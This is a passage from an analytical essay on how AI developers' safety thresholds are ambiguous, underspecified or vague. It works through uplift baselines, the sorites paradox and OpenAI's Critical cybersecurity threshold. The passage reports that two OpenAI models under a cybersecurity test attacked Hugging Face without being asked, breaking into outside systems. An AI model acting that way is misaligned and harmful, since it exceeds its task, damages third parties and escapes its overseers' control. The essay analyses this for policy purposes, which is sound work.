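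American courts face a similar difficulty when a government agency interprets a regulation it wrote. They sometimes defer to the agency, but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court limited when they may do so. The regulation must remain genuinely ambiguous after the judge has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation, and the agency's reading must not be a rationalisation after the fact or a position adopted for the lawsuit. OpenAI would struggle to earn deference under a comparable standard, because the ordinary tools favour the strict reading and OpenAI first made its own reading public when it announced the decision that depended on it.

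Rejecting every late claim of ambiguity would be too harsh, because drafters make honest mistakes and some only come to light when an unexpected case arises. But a developer can still be held to the stricter duty while it corrects the text. A developer that follows the strict reading of OpenAI's table also satisfies OpenAI's reading, so it can act safely without first settling which is right. The drawback is that it may delay a model or build safeguards that the model didn't need. A general rule requiring the strict reading might also encourage companies to promise less. For an existing promise, though, the developer can limit the delay and extra work by publishing its interpretation before it knows which of its models will benefit.

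## Underspecification: when a threshold leaves out a condition

Drafters fix an underspecified threshold by adding the missing condition, whereas they fix an ambiguous one by choosing between readings that its words already allow. Thresholds about uplift often need several conditions added, because how much a model helps people depends on who they are, what else they could have used and how long they have.

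### One model and three baselines

Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards to any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of producing a certain pathogen. It runs a flawless trial, in which 12% of novices succeed with the new model. With rival companies' models 10% succeed, with the internet but no AI 4% do, and with the tools of 2021 only 2% do. (All these figures are made up.)

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Uplift | Must the developer add safeguards? |
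|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival models | 10% | 12% | 1.2 times | No |
| Internet alone | 4% | 12% | 3 times | Yes |
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 12% | 6 times | Yes |

Nobody disputes the trial, and "doubles" is perfectly sharp. But whether the developer owes anyone safeguards depends on a baseline that it never named.

Comparing the model with its rivals shows how much this release adds today, while comparing it with the internet alone shows how much AI adds to other resources. The sixfold rise since 2021 combines three changes. Better online resources doubled the success rate, from 2% to 4%. AI models already on the market then multiplied it by 2.5, and the new model multiplied it by 1.2 (2 × 2.5 × 1.2 = 6). A developer that uses the 2021 baseline therefore counts improvements it had no part in, while one that uses rival models as the baseline leaves out what existing AI models already contributed.

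### Six other conditions

Uplift may be smallest for the least and most skilled users. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory might fail with or without the model, and a specialist might succeed either way. If a threshold doesn't specify the user's skill, the same model could therefore cross it with some users and not with others. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies people by their resources instead, as "low to medium resourced actors". That includes a specialist with little money and excludes a wealthy beginner, the reverse of a threshold about novices.

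The number of people matters even if each of them works alone. If n novices try independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For fifty novices in the example, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% with the tools of 2021 and 99.8% with the new model. An evaluator who uses this measure finds a rise of only about 1.6 times, less than a doubling, while one who considers a single novice's chance of success finds a sixfold rise. The expected number of successes among the fifty also rises sixfold, from one to six.

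The model may make little difference if the time allowed is very short or very long. Perhaps nobody can finish in a week, whatever tools they use, while a determined novice with ten years could take a degree in the subject and no longer need the model.

A threshold may also leave out whether the model's safeguards should be on during testing. If evaluators test a model that refuses dangerous requests, they may find no uplift. But a threshold used to decide when to add safeguards becomes circular if evaluators leave them on. The safeguards keep the model below the threshold, the developer concludes that they are unnecessary, and removing them puts the model above the threshold again. OpenAI avoids this by testing a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, likewise called for tests without safety mechanisms,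 on the assumption that attackers might get round them or steal the model.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out what a model can do. Plain questions may reveal far less than an attacker could get by retraining the model or connecting it to other software. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because the techniques keep improving. Google warns that outsiders may try much harder to bring out a capability than it does when assessing the risk. For AI research, though, Google doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does itself.

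Finally, harms can be counted per event or added up across events. OpenAI counts thousands of victims as severe harm, but doesn't specify whether they must all come from the same event. If forty attacks each kill fifty people, the total is 2,000 deaths, but no single attack comes close to killing thousands. California's SB 53 does mention "a single incident", but it is unclear how much of the sentence those words apply to.

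### What the frameworks specify

The text of OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies two of these conditions, the baseline (the tools of 2021) and the user's skill ("a basic relevant technical background"). It also gives the comparison group "unlimited access" to the old tools, so nobody can inflate the uplift by assuming that novices in 2021 couldn't afford scientific journal subscriptions. The framework's general testing rules cover safeguards and elicitation.

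The threshold still omits the time allowed, the money available and the number of people working together. It also leaves unclear how much of an attack the model has to help with. OpenAI asks whether novices could "create" a threat, which may or may not include releasing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a comparable threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The table compares this threshold with OpenAI's threshold, Anthropic's 2025 version, and Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table also includes conditions from each document's general testing rules.

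| Condition | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tools of 2021 | Online resources of 2023 | Not stated | No generative AI |
| User | Basic relevant technical background | Basic scientific background, funding, no specialised expertise | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Low to medium resources |
| Number of users | Not stated | Individuals or groups | Individuals or groups | Not stated |
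| Time | Not stated | Up to one year | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Off | Off | Not stated | Off |
| Elicitation | Best available settings and software | What a realistic attacker could manage | Not stated | "Appropriate" software and computing power |

Anthropic's 2025 version is the most complete of the four, but its main table and appendix were inconsistent. In the table, the model had to help people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix described "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helped people make a weapon but not use it would have met only the appendix's description.

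By 2026 Anthropic had dropped the baseline and the time limit from this threshold. The next row of the same table, on novel weapons, still has a baseline of a world with access only to "the best AI models as of 2023". A reader might assume that this baseline also applies to the row above, or might infer from its absence there that it does not. The older baseline was also unclear, because "2023-level online resources" could include the chatbots that people were already using in 2023.

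The omission has little effect on Anthropic at present. In May 2025 the company adopted stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for the relevant models, and it promises to keep protections at least as strong whatever a new model's uplift. The omission matters more for other companies, because Anthropic now offers these thresholds as recommendations to the whole industry. Two developers could apply the row in good faith and reach opposite results if one measured uplift over a library and the other over last month's chatbots. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge.

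Google's threshold concerns uplift "in reference scenarios" but doesn't describe those scenarios, which could specify the time and the number of people. One footnote gives the baseline for all of Google's misuse thresholds.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A baseline can stay at one date or move forward as tools improve. The main argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by a factor of 1.2 over the best model already available, starting from 2%. No release comes near doubling the rate, so under a moving baseline no developer ever has to act. Yet after ten releases the success rate is just over 12%, because 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2. Under a baseline fixed at the start, the fourth release crosses the doubling threshold.

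A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. Evaluators can no longer test a control group from 2021, and people who learned to do research with AI may do worse without it than people did before AI existed. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice" and described the baseline as a way to clarify what the threshold meant. Evaluators can still estimate uplift from a known baseline, which they can't do if nobody has named one.

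Google's baseline, a world without generative AI, is partly fixed. It permanently excludes chatbots but sets no date for other technology, so it rises as websites, laboratory equipment and other kinds of software improve. In the example, the baseline would be 4% today and perhaps higher in five years.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research referred to the rate of progress, but it then ran into a related gap. A rate can be fast compared with the past or with what it would have been without AI. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by ten points a year on some index and still do, but would now improve by only four without AI tools. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without those tools, but no faster than it was in the past.

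Version 3.4, which took effect in July, settles this case. Anthropic explains that it would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend may continue if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. The rate must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant contributions from AI. The earlier drafters had removed an ambiguity from the clause but left an omission in it, which people noticed only when they discussed a case the clause could not decide.

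### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI combines a fixed baseline with a clause that responds to competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

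A rival's release therefore doesn't change whether OpenAI's model has crossed the threshold. In the example, the model still gives six times the success rate of 2021, so OpenAI would still have to call it High, and only the response may change. Changing the response is better than moving the threshold's baseline, because the public still learns that the model is dangerous and can see that competition is the reason for the weaker safeguards.

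The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets only a weak lower limit on safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, OpenAI's scored 90, and a rival released a similar model with a score of 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. If another company then released one at 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the world before the rival's release or after it. The wording suggests the world after, because it concerns the effect of making the adjustment. By then the rival may have done most of the damage, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add little to it.

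Other developers give competitors' models a larger role or an earlier one. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was merely "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Anthropic's current rules, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve a decision to go ahead if the argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Google treats other public models as an ordinary factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Each company's release may add little risk even when the models together have made an attack much easier.

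### Conditions left out on purpose

Developers sometimes omit conditions deliberately, for example to keep sensitive information secret. Anthropic kept a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Because it considered the list sensitive, it planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, which left everyone else with a less complete threshold.

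More often, drafters put off a decision because they expect to know more later. Anthropic's policy originally arranged its safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third levels in detail and, as Anthropic put it in February 2026, "intentionally left the later ASLs (ASL-4 and beyond) largely undefined". The 2025 version had a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but it specified only that such a model was expected to need the fourth level, with details to follow. An evaluator could have found that a model had crossed the threshold, but nobody could have checked whether Anthropic had responded as promised, because the policy had not yet defined what Anthropic had to do.

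The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI also left the safeguards for its Critical level unspecified. However, OpenAI committed to halting development by default until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The clause became relevant in August 2026, almost sixteen months after OpenAI wrote it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It listed stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. It did not halt all development.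 According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it two days later with significantly stronger protections.

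Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on details that the clause omits. The clause doesn't specify whether the halt applies to a model that might be Critical, or only to one that OpenAI has designated Critical. It also doesn't specify where OpenAI has to set out the safeguards, or who decides that they meet a Critical standard. If an internal list is enough, the halt could end on the day it began. If the safeguards have to be in the published framework, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra once it was Critical and waited for the revised framework. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it paused the riskiest work before it was sure the clause applied. But the April 2025 framework contains no Critical standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare the new protections with.

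### Whether to wait

There are good reasons to leave some details until later. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and a list of safeguards written then would have barely covered models that browse the web and run code on their own. Early details can also do harm. Anthropic had required comprehensive tests every three months, and later found that this forced its teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin, because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to justify a precise figure. Google reserves the right to choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time.

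Waiting to write the rule until a model is about to cross the threshold is risky, because the developer then has a finished or half-finished product at stake and can fit the standard to the safeguards it already has. Anthropic recognised this temptation in 2026, when it wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It restructured the policy instead, partly because it doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone.

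Safeguards also take time to build, and staff can't build to a standard that nobody has written. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A developer needs to learn about such limits years before it has a model that requires that level of security.

These objections apply more to some postponed details than to others. No one can know the best monitoring software for a model three generations away, so guessing would be pointless. But a developer already knows enough to name who will write the missing standard, where it will be published, and what happens if a model reaches the threshold first. Anthropic's 2025 policy did part of this by promising to identify the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. OpenAI had the strictest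 fallback. A fallback that strict penalizes delay, which gives the developer a reason to draft early but also a reason to find that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

### Which conditions to fill

No threshold can state every condition. A drafter only needs to specify a condition if its plausible values lead to different verdicts on whether the threshold has been crossed. For example, the drafter doesn't need to specify that the novices have electricity.

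To apply this test, she starts from one complete description of a case and changes one condition at a time. For the earlier promise about models that at least double the success rate, she could start with a case in which a lone novice has a month, the baseline is the tools of 2021, safeguards are off, and elicitation is skilled. The figures are again invented.

| Change from the starting case | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift | At least doubled? |
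|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 12% | 6 times | Yes |
| Baseline is rival models | 10% | 12% | 1.2 times | No |
| User is an experienced microbiologist | 40% | 60% | 1.5 times | No |
| Safeguards are on | 2% | 2.2% | 1.1 times | No |
| Evaluators ask only plain questions | 2% | 3.6% | 1.8 times | No |
| User has a year | 10% | 30% | 3 times | Yes |
| Four people work together | 10% | 25% | 2.5 times | Yes |
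| Four people work together for a year | 30% | 48% | 1.6 times | No |

The drafter has to specify the baseline, the user's skill, the state of the safeguards and the level of elicitation, because changing any one of them reverses the verdict. Changing only the time allowed or only the number of people doesn't reverse it, but changing both does, so she needs to specify just one of the two. If she sets the time at a month, the verdict is the same for one person and for four. She doesn't need to specify how to count harms, because this promise concerns only the chance of success.

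The results depend on the model she imagined, so she should repeat the exercise with several others, particularly ones close to the threshold, where a small difference in conditions is most likely to change the result. She will still miss some conditions, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research, and will have to add them when a case shows they are missing.

With defaults, a framework doesn't have to repeat every condition in every threshold. Google's footnote on generative AI and OpenAI's general rules on elicitation are examples. A framework could also include a default for conditions that nobody thought of, such as requiring evaluators to use whichever plausible value gives the highest uplift. This would favour caution and prevent the developer from picking a convenient value after seeing the results. People could still disagree about which values are plausible, but they would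 have much less to disagree about.

Filling in the conditions does not make a vague word precise. If the drafter specifies every condition but replaces "at least doubles" with Anthropic's phrase "significantly help", two evaluators who agree on the conditions and the results may still not know whether a rise from 2% to 4% counts as significant help.

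## Vagueness: borderline cases of terms such as "significant uplift"

Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards to any model that gives a novice "significant uplift" in producing a certain pathogen. It has specified the baseline, the time allowed and every other condition that could change the verdict, and "significant" means large. Uplift is the novice's chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it, so a model that makes no difference has an uplift of 1. (These figures, like the others about uplift below, are invented.)

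If the chance without the model is 2%, an uplift factor of 5 raises it to 10%, which is clearly significant, while a factor of 1.2 raises it to 2.4%, which clearly isn't. A factor of 2.5 raises it to 5%, and two careful people who agree on all the figures could disagree about whether that is significant.

### The sorites argument

Suppose 401 models are ranked by uplift, from 5.00 down to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. Each step amounts to a difference of one success in 5,000 attempts. Someone could then argue as follows.

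1. An uplift of 5.00 is significant.
2. If the uplift of any model in the row is significant, so is the uplift of the next model, which is 0.01 lower.
3. Therefore an uplift of 1.00 is significant.

The last model gives no help at all, so the conclusion is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. An uplift of 1.00 is not significant, and adding 0.01 never makes it significant, so an uplift of 5.00 is not significant either. Developers are more likely to meet this second version. A company that released a model at 2.40 without safeguards now has one at 2.41, and nobody wants to claim that one more success in 5,000 attempts makes the new model dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) quotes Dorothy Edgington's description of a dieter who reasons the same way about each chocolate.

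Philosophers usually credit the argument to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC, and its name comes from the Greek word for a heap. Most who have worked on it reject the second premise, for different reasons.

| Theory | Status of the second premise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | False | The word has a sharp cutoff that nobody can discover, so one step in the row crosses it |
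| Supervaluationism | False | Some step crosses the line wherever one draws it, though no step does so on every way of drawing it |
| Three-valued logic | Not true | Steps between two borderline models are neither true nor false |
| Degree theories | Very slightly less than true | Each step loses a little truth, and the losses add up |
| Contextualism | False | Each step holds while someone compares those two models, but the steps do not all hold in a single context |

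Degree theorists can explain why the premise looks so plausible. Suppose that "this uplift is significant" is completely true at 4.00, completely false at 1.50, and loses truth evenly in between. Over the 250 steps of 0.01 between those points, the claim loses 0.004 of its truth at each step. That loss is too small to notice at any one step, but together the 250 losses take the claim from completely true to completely false.

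Contextualists have a different explanation. In Diana Raffman's version, a person who works down the row and switches to "not significant" at 2.30 also changes her mind at that moment about several models she has just passed, so she never judges two neighbours differently at the same time. If this is right, the order in which a panel of evaluators sees the models could affect its decisions.

Whichever theory is correct, a developer can't use the argument to clear a model with an uplift of 5.00, even though each small step from a harmless model to that one seems acceptable.

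### Admissible cutoffs

Supervaluationism is the most useful of these theories for a drafter because it separates the questions a vague word settles from those it leaves open. Kit Fine gave the classic account in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975).

The method considers every precisification of "significant". In this example, each one is a cutoff c, and an uplift r counts as significant if r ≥ c. A cutoff is admissible only if it classifies the clear cases correctly. Cutoffs of 1.1 and 6 are inadmissible because the first would count an uplift of 1.2 as significant and the second would exclude an uplift of 5.

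Suppose the admissible cutoffs run from 1.5 to 4. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible cutoff, and determinately false if it is false on every one. If the admissible cutoffs give different results, the case is borderline. That gives three regions:

- r ≥ 4: determinately significant
- 1.5 ≤ r < 4: borderline
- r < 1.5: determinately not significant

The next table applies four of the admissible cutoffs to four models.

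| Uplift | Cutoff 1.5 | Cutoff 2 | Cutoff 3 | Cutoff 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Determinately significant |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Borderline |
| 2.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Borderline |
| 1.2 | No | No | No | No | Determinately not significant |

Although uplifts of 2.5 and 3 are both borderline, 3 must count as significant if 2.5 does, because 3 reaches every cutoff that 2.5 reaches. The sentence "If 2.5 is significant, so is 3" is therefore determinately true, even though neither half is. Fine called such links penumbral connections. They limit what a developer can do in the borderline region. If it adds safeguards to one model because an uplift of 2.5 is significant, it can't release the next model without them on the grounds that 3 is not, unless it admits that it has changed its standard.

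This link is a problem for some degree theories. On the even scale above, "2.5 is significant" is 0.4 true and "3 is not significant" is also 0.4 true. The usual rule makes "A and B" only as true as its less true part, so "2.5 is significant and 3 is not" is 0.4 true. But no cutoff makes that statement true, so it should be plainly false.

Supervaluationism has the odd consequence that it is determinately true that there is a lowest significant uplift, but no particular number is determinately the lowest. This is because each admissible cutoff sets a different lowest value. Critics find it hard to accept that a lowest value exists if no particular number can be it. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, accepts this oddity because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

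A developer has to draw a line somewhere in order to act, and nobody can show from the meaning of "significant" alone that a line at 2 is right and a line at 3 is wrong. Critics can still argue that a line at 3 is reckless, but they need to base that argument on the danger involved.

### Why the range itself is vague

The limits of 1.5 and 4 were made up for convenience. If 1.5 is an admissible cutoff, it is hard to see why 1.49 isn't, and someone could repeat the sorites argument with "admissible" in place of "significant". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

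Suppose competent speakers would start the borderline range anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 and end it anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5. On all their choices, an uplift of 5 is determinately significant, 1.2 is determinately not significant, and 2.5 is borderline. But 3.8 is borderline on some choices and determinately significant on others. The four new limits are no better than the old ones, because each could also have been slightly different.

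Timothy Williamson argues against supervaluationism using higher-order vagueness, which here means vagueness about which cutoffs are admissible. He argues that, given such vagueness, truth on every admissible cutoff lacks some of the properties people expect of truth. Keefe disputes this. Mark Sainsbury concludes more broadly that a vague word has no boundaries at all, and compares falling under a vague word to being attracted to a magnetic pole.

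Adding a third outcome for borderline cases creates a practical difficulty, because it replaces one vague boundary with two. For example, a developer might promise to add safeguards if uplift is clearly significant, to add none if it clearly isn't, and to send everything in between to a panel. The third outcome may still be worth adding, because an evaluator who can't decide whether a model is borderline or clearly harmless can send it to the panel, and if she was too cautious, the only consequence is an unnecessary review.

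### Uplift along several dimensions

So far uplift has been a single number, but models can help people in several ways. Suppose model A raises the chance of success from 5% to 15% for 50 people with some laboratory training, without making them any faster. Model B cuts the time that 10,000 people need from a year to six months, but leaves each person's chance of success at 1%.

Model A raises the expected number of successes from 2.5 to 7.5. Model B adds no successes. About 100 people would eventually succeed with or without it, but with it they succeed six months sooner, and the police have half as long to find them. It isn't obvious which model gives more uplift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about colour. If two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, there may be no answer to which is redder.

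The sorites argument needs cases that fall in order along one dimension. With several dimensions, a precisification has to include a way of weighing them as well as a cutoff. One simple way is to let c be the factor by which a model raises the chance of success, let t be the factor by which it speeds up the work, and give c a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = w × c + (1 − w) × t.

Model A has c = 3 and t = 1, so its score is 1 + 2w. Model B has c = 1 and t = 2, so its score is 2 − w. If the cutoff is 1.8 and the two dimensions have equal weight, A scores 2.0 and is significant, while B scores 1.5 and isn't. If w is only 0.1, A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.9, so the verdicts change places. (The formula also leaves out how many people each model helps, which would need a weight of its own.)

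There is therefore no penumbral connection between A and B. A developer that has added safeguards to A can consistently release B without them, or the other way round. To be consistent, a developer that has added safeguards to A only has to add them to models that are at least as dangerous as A in every respect, such as one that triples the chance and halves the time for the same people.

OpenAI's thresholds have several dimensions too. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for biology because it could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. The proportion of people helped is a separate dimension from the amount of help each person gets. OpenAI mentions scale, threat actor and cost when it explains what makes an outcome "net new", but it doesn't explain how to compare a small change in one with a large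 change in another.

The commentary also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague". It objects that the threshold requires automation, when models may make human attackers far more effective before they automate anything. OpenAI's wording, "including by automating", lets the company count a model that helps attackers without automating anything, but does not require it to.

Legal philosophers have studied terms of this kind. In *The Language of Law* (2014), Andrei Marmor uses "extravagant vagueness" for terms with several dimensions that have no common measure. In *Vagueness in Law and Language* (1994), Jeremy Waldron distinguishes vagueness from "contestability". A term is contestable, roughly, if it expresses an evaluation and people have a history of using it for rival standards. For example, two people may disagree about whether a punishment is "cruel" because they disagree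 about what makes punishments wrong, and each thinks the other is mistaken.

"Significant" is less contested than "cruel", but calling an uplift significant in a safety threshold is still an evaluation, because it implies that the uplift warrants safeguards. If one evaluator cares most about the number of attackers and another cares most about their speed, they disagree about which catastrophes matter most, rather than hesitating over a borderline case. When uplift is measured on a single dimension, two evaluators can agree that 2.5 is borderline and settle it by convention. When they disagree about how to weight several dimensions, any convention favors one of their views, so a developer that adopts one should explain its reasons.

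### Cases nobody foresaw

Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945) uses the term "open texture" for the way a word can seem precise until a strange case comes up. People can easily tell which animals are cats, but they would not know what to call something that looked like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. He thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can write a rule for every case that might arise.

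H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. Its drafters were thinking of ordinary cars, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The drafters never decided how much quiet in the park they would give up for children's games, so studying the word "vehicle" can't settle whether the toy is banned. Whoever applies the rule has to make that decision.

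AI thresholds are particularly prone to open texture because their drafters are describing systems that do not exist yet. One of OpenAI's Critical conditions for self-improvement is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The fraction is exact, but the condition assumes that models come in generations. If a developer improved a single model slightly every day, it would be unclear when one generation ended and the next began.

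The phrase "without human intervention" in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity could also have borderline cases. If a model pays a stranger to plug a device into an office computer, a human has taken part in the attack, but only on the model's instructions. OpenAI handles this better in its description of long-range autonomy, where the model must act "without being directed by a human" and may need to deceive people. The stranger doesn't direct the model, so the case clearly fits that wording.

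### "Meaningful", "substantially" and "dramatic"

OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" novices to create known threats. OpenAI explains that its thresholds describe capabilities that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm", which repeats the vague word. The column on risk is more helpful because it refers to a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks. A reader can therefore reject any precise reading that counts a rise from one chance in a billion to three in a billion merely because the chance has tripled, but the column doesn't specify how large an increase is enough.

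The vagueness of "enable" may matter more than the vagueness of an adjective such as "meaningful". Enabling a novice to produce a pathogen means making them able to produce it, and it is unclear whether a novice with a 10% chance of success is able to. If being able means succeeding at least half the time, a novice who starts at 2% needs a 25-fold uplift. A much smaller uplift would be enough if being able means having any realistic chance. Two evaluators could therefore agree that a fivefold uplift is meaningful and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

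Anthropic's March 2025 summary of version 2.1 of its policy describes a new threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". "Substantially" is vague in the same way as "significant", and development capabilities have several dimensions, including speed, cost and secrecy. "Moderately resourced" is also hard to apply, because a rich state with few scientists and a poor state with many could both qualify, or neither. A model clearly meets a threshold like this only if it clearly satisfies every term, and clearly failing one term is enough to fall short. Each added vague term therefore gives a developer another possible reason to find that its model falls short.

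Version 2.1 also split Anthropic's threshold for AI research in two. The lower level was the ability to "fully automate" entry-level research work. The higher was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is roughly growth in training computation, with better algorithms counted as extra computation. "Dramatic" alone would leave many borderline cases, but the policy tied it to the comparison with two years of progress in one. "Fully" is sharper than "dramatic" or "substantially", because an agent that needs any help does not, strictly speaking, fully automate the work. The drawback is that an agent could do 99% of the work and still not meet the threshold.

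### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, several AI policy specialists thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions.

1. Equipped with tools and working without human help, it can build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened" critical systems in the real world.
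2. It can plan and carry out, from start to finish, "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when it has "only a high level desired goal".

Nolan reported the dispute on 25 July. Calvin, of Encode, told her that the internal model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not cross the line, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level, but a spokesperson said the company was conducting a review and would publish a technical report. OpenAI had also committed to discussing the results with its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee under the framework.

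On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level "rather than Critical". GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the July attack, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, describing it as the first model at that level and saying that it had played no part in the attack. These statements imply that OpenAI had designated neither of the July models as Critical. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement which part of the threshold those models failed to meet.

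Nolan's sources questioned the meaning of only one phrase, "of all severity levels", but other vague words in the threshold could decide the case.

The word "many" in the first condition is vague because it doesn't specify how many systems a model must be able to break into. If the admissible cutoffs ran from 5 to 50, a model that could break into exactly 12 would be borderline even for someone who knew everything about it. The July models got through the defences of two organisations, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which is not many. But the condition concerns what a model can do, and how much those two break-ins prove about other systems is a question of evidence.

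The threshold also leaves unclear what to count. OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and had turned them into working attacks. It also reported that Astra had found two zero-day flaws during a test on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. These are two or three systems if each product counts as one, but they could be millions if each computer running the products counts. OpenAI concluded from all its tests together that Astra met the threshold, and did not give a number of systems.

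"Hardened" appears in both conditions. Systems can be hardened to different degrees and in different ways, for instance through timely software updates, isolation from other systems, or constant monitoring. The High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so the Critical threshold presumably requires defences at least as strong. In September, OpenAI paraphrased the threshold using "well-protected", and Nolan wrote "well-defended", but both terms are about as vague as "hardened". Evaluators may also be tempted to conclude from a successful attack that the target wasn't hardened. If they reason that way, no model can meet the condition. They can avoid this by classifying targets before the test.

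"Novel" may matter most, because the second condition doesn't require many systems or exploits of every severity. Nolan's paraphrase is an "entirely new attack strategy". Even a very capable attacker might never meet that standard, because most attacks combine familiar techniques. But in the column on risk, OpenAI gives "novel zero-days" and "novel methods of command-and-control" as examples of what makes a cyber operation novel. (Command and control is how an attacker communicates with the machines it has taken over.) This suggests that an attack can be novel because one of its parts is new. The July attack used previously unknown flaws, so on this reading there is a good case for calling it novel.

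OpenAI could answer that the examples describe operations, while the condition requires a novel strategy, and that a familiar plan doesn't become a new strategy just because it exploits a new flaw. That is one possible way to make "novel strategy" precise, though the examples make it harder to defend. OpenAI's summaries don't settle the question. On 1 September it described Astra as able to develop "ways to exploit" unknown flaws, and two days later it wrote "new ways to exploit them".

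In requiring that the model has "only a high level desired goal", the drafters seem to have pictured a user who tells it what to attack. They may not have foreseen a case like the July models, which were supposed to do well in a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face without any user asking them to. Although nobody had given these models the goal of a cyberattack, they arguably meet the condition, because it appears to be about how little guidance a model needs, and a model that picks its own target has needed less than one that receives a target from a user.

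The critics therefore have a better case under the second condition than under the first, though not a conclusive one, because OpenAI has some room to interpret "novel" and "hardened". OpenAI's decisions about Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with each other, because it found Astra significantly more capable and a single cutoff could separate the two models. Neither announcement includes test results for the unreleased July model, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same cutoff to it as it later applied to Astra.

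### Moving or narrowing the borderline region

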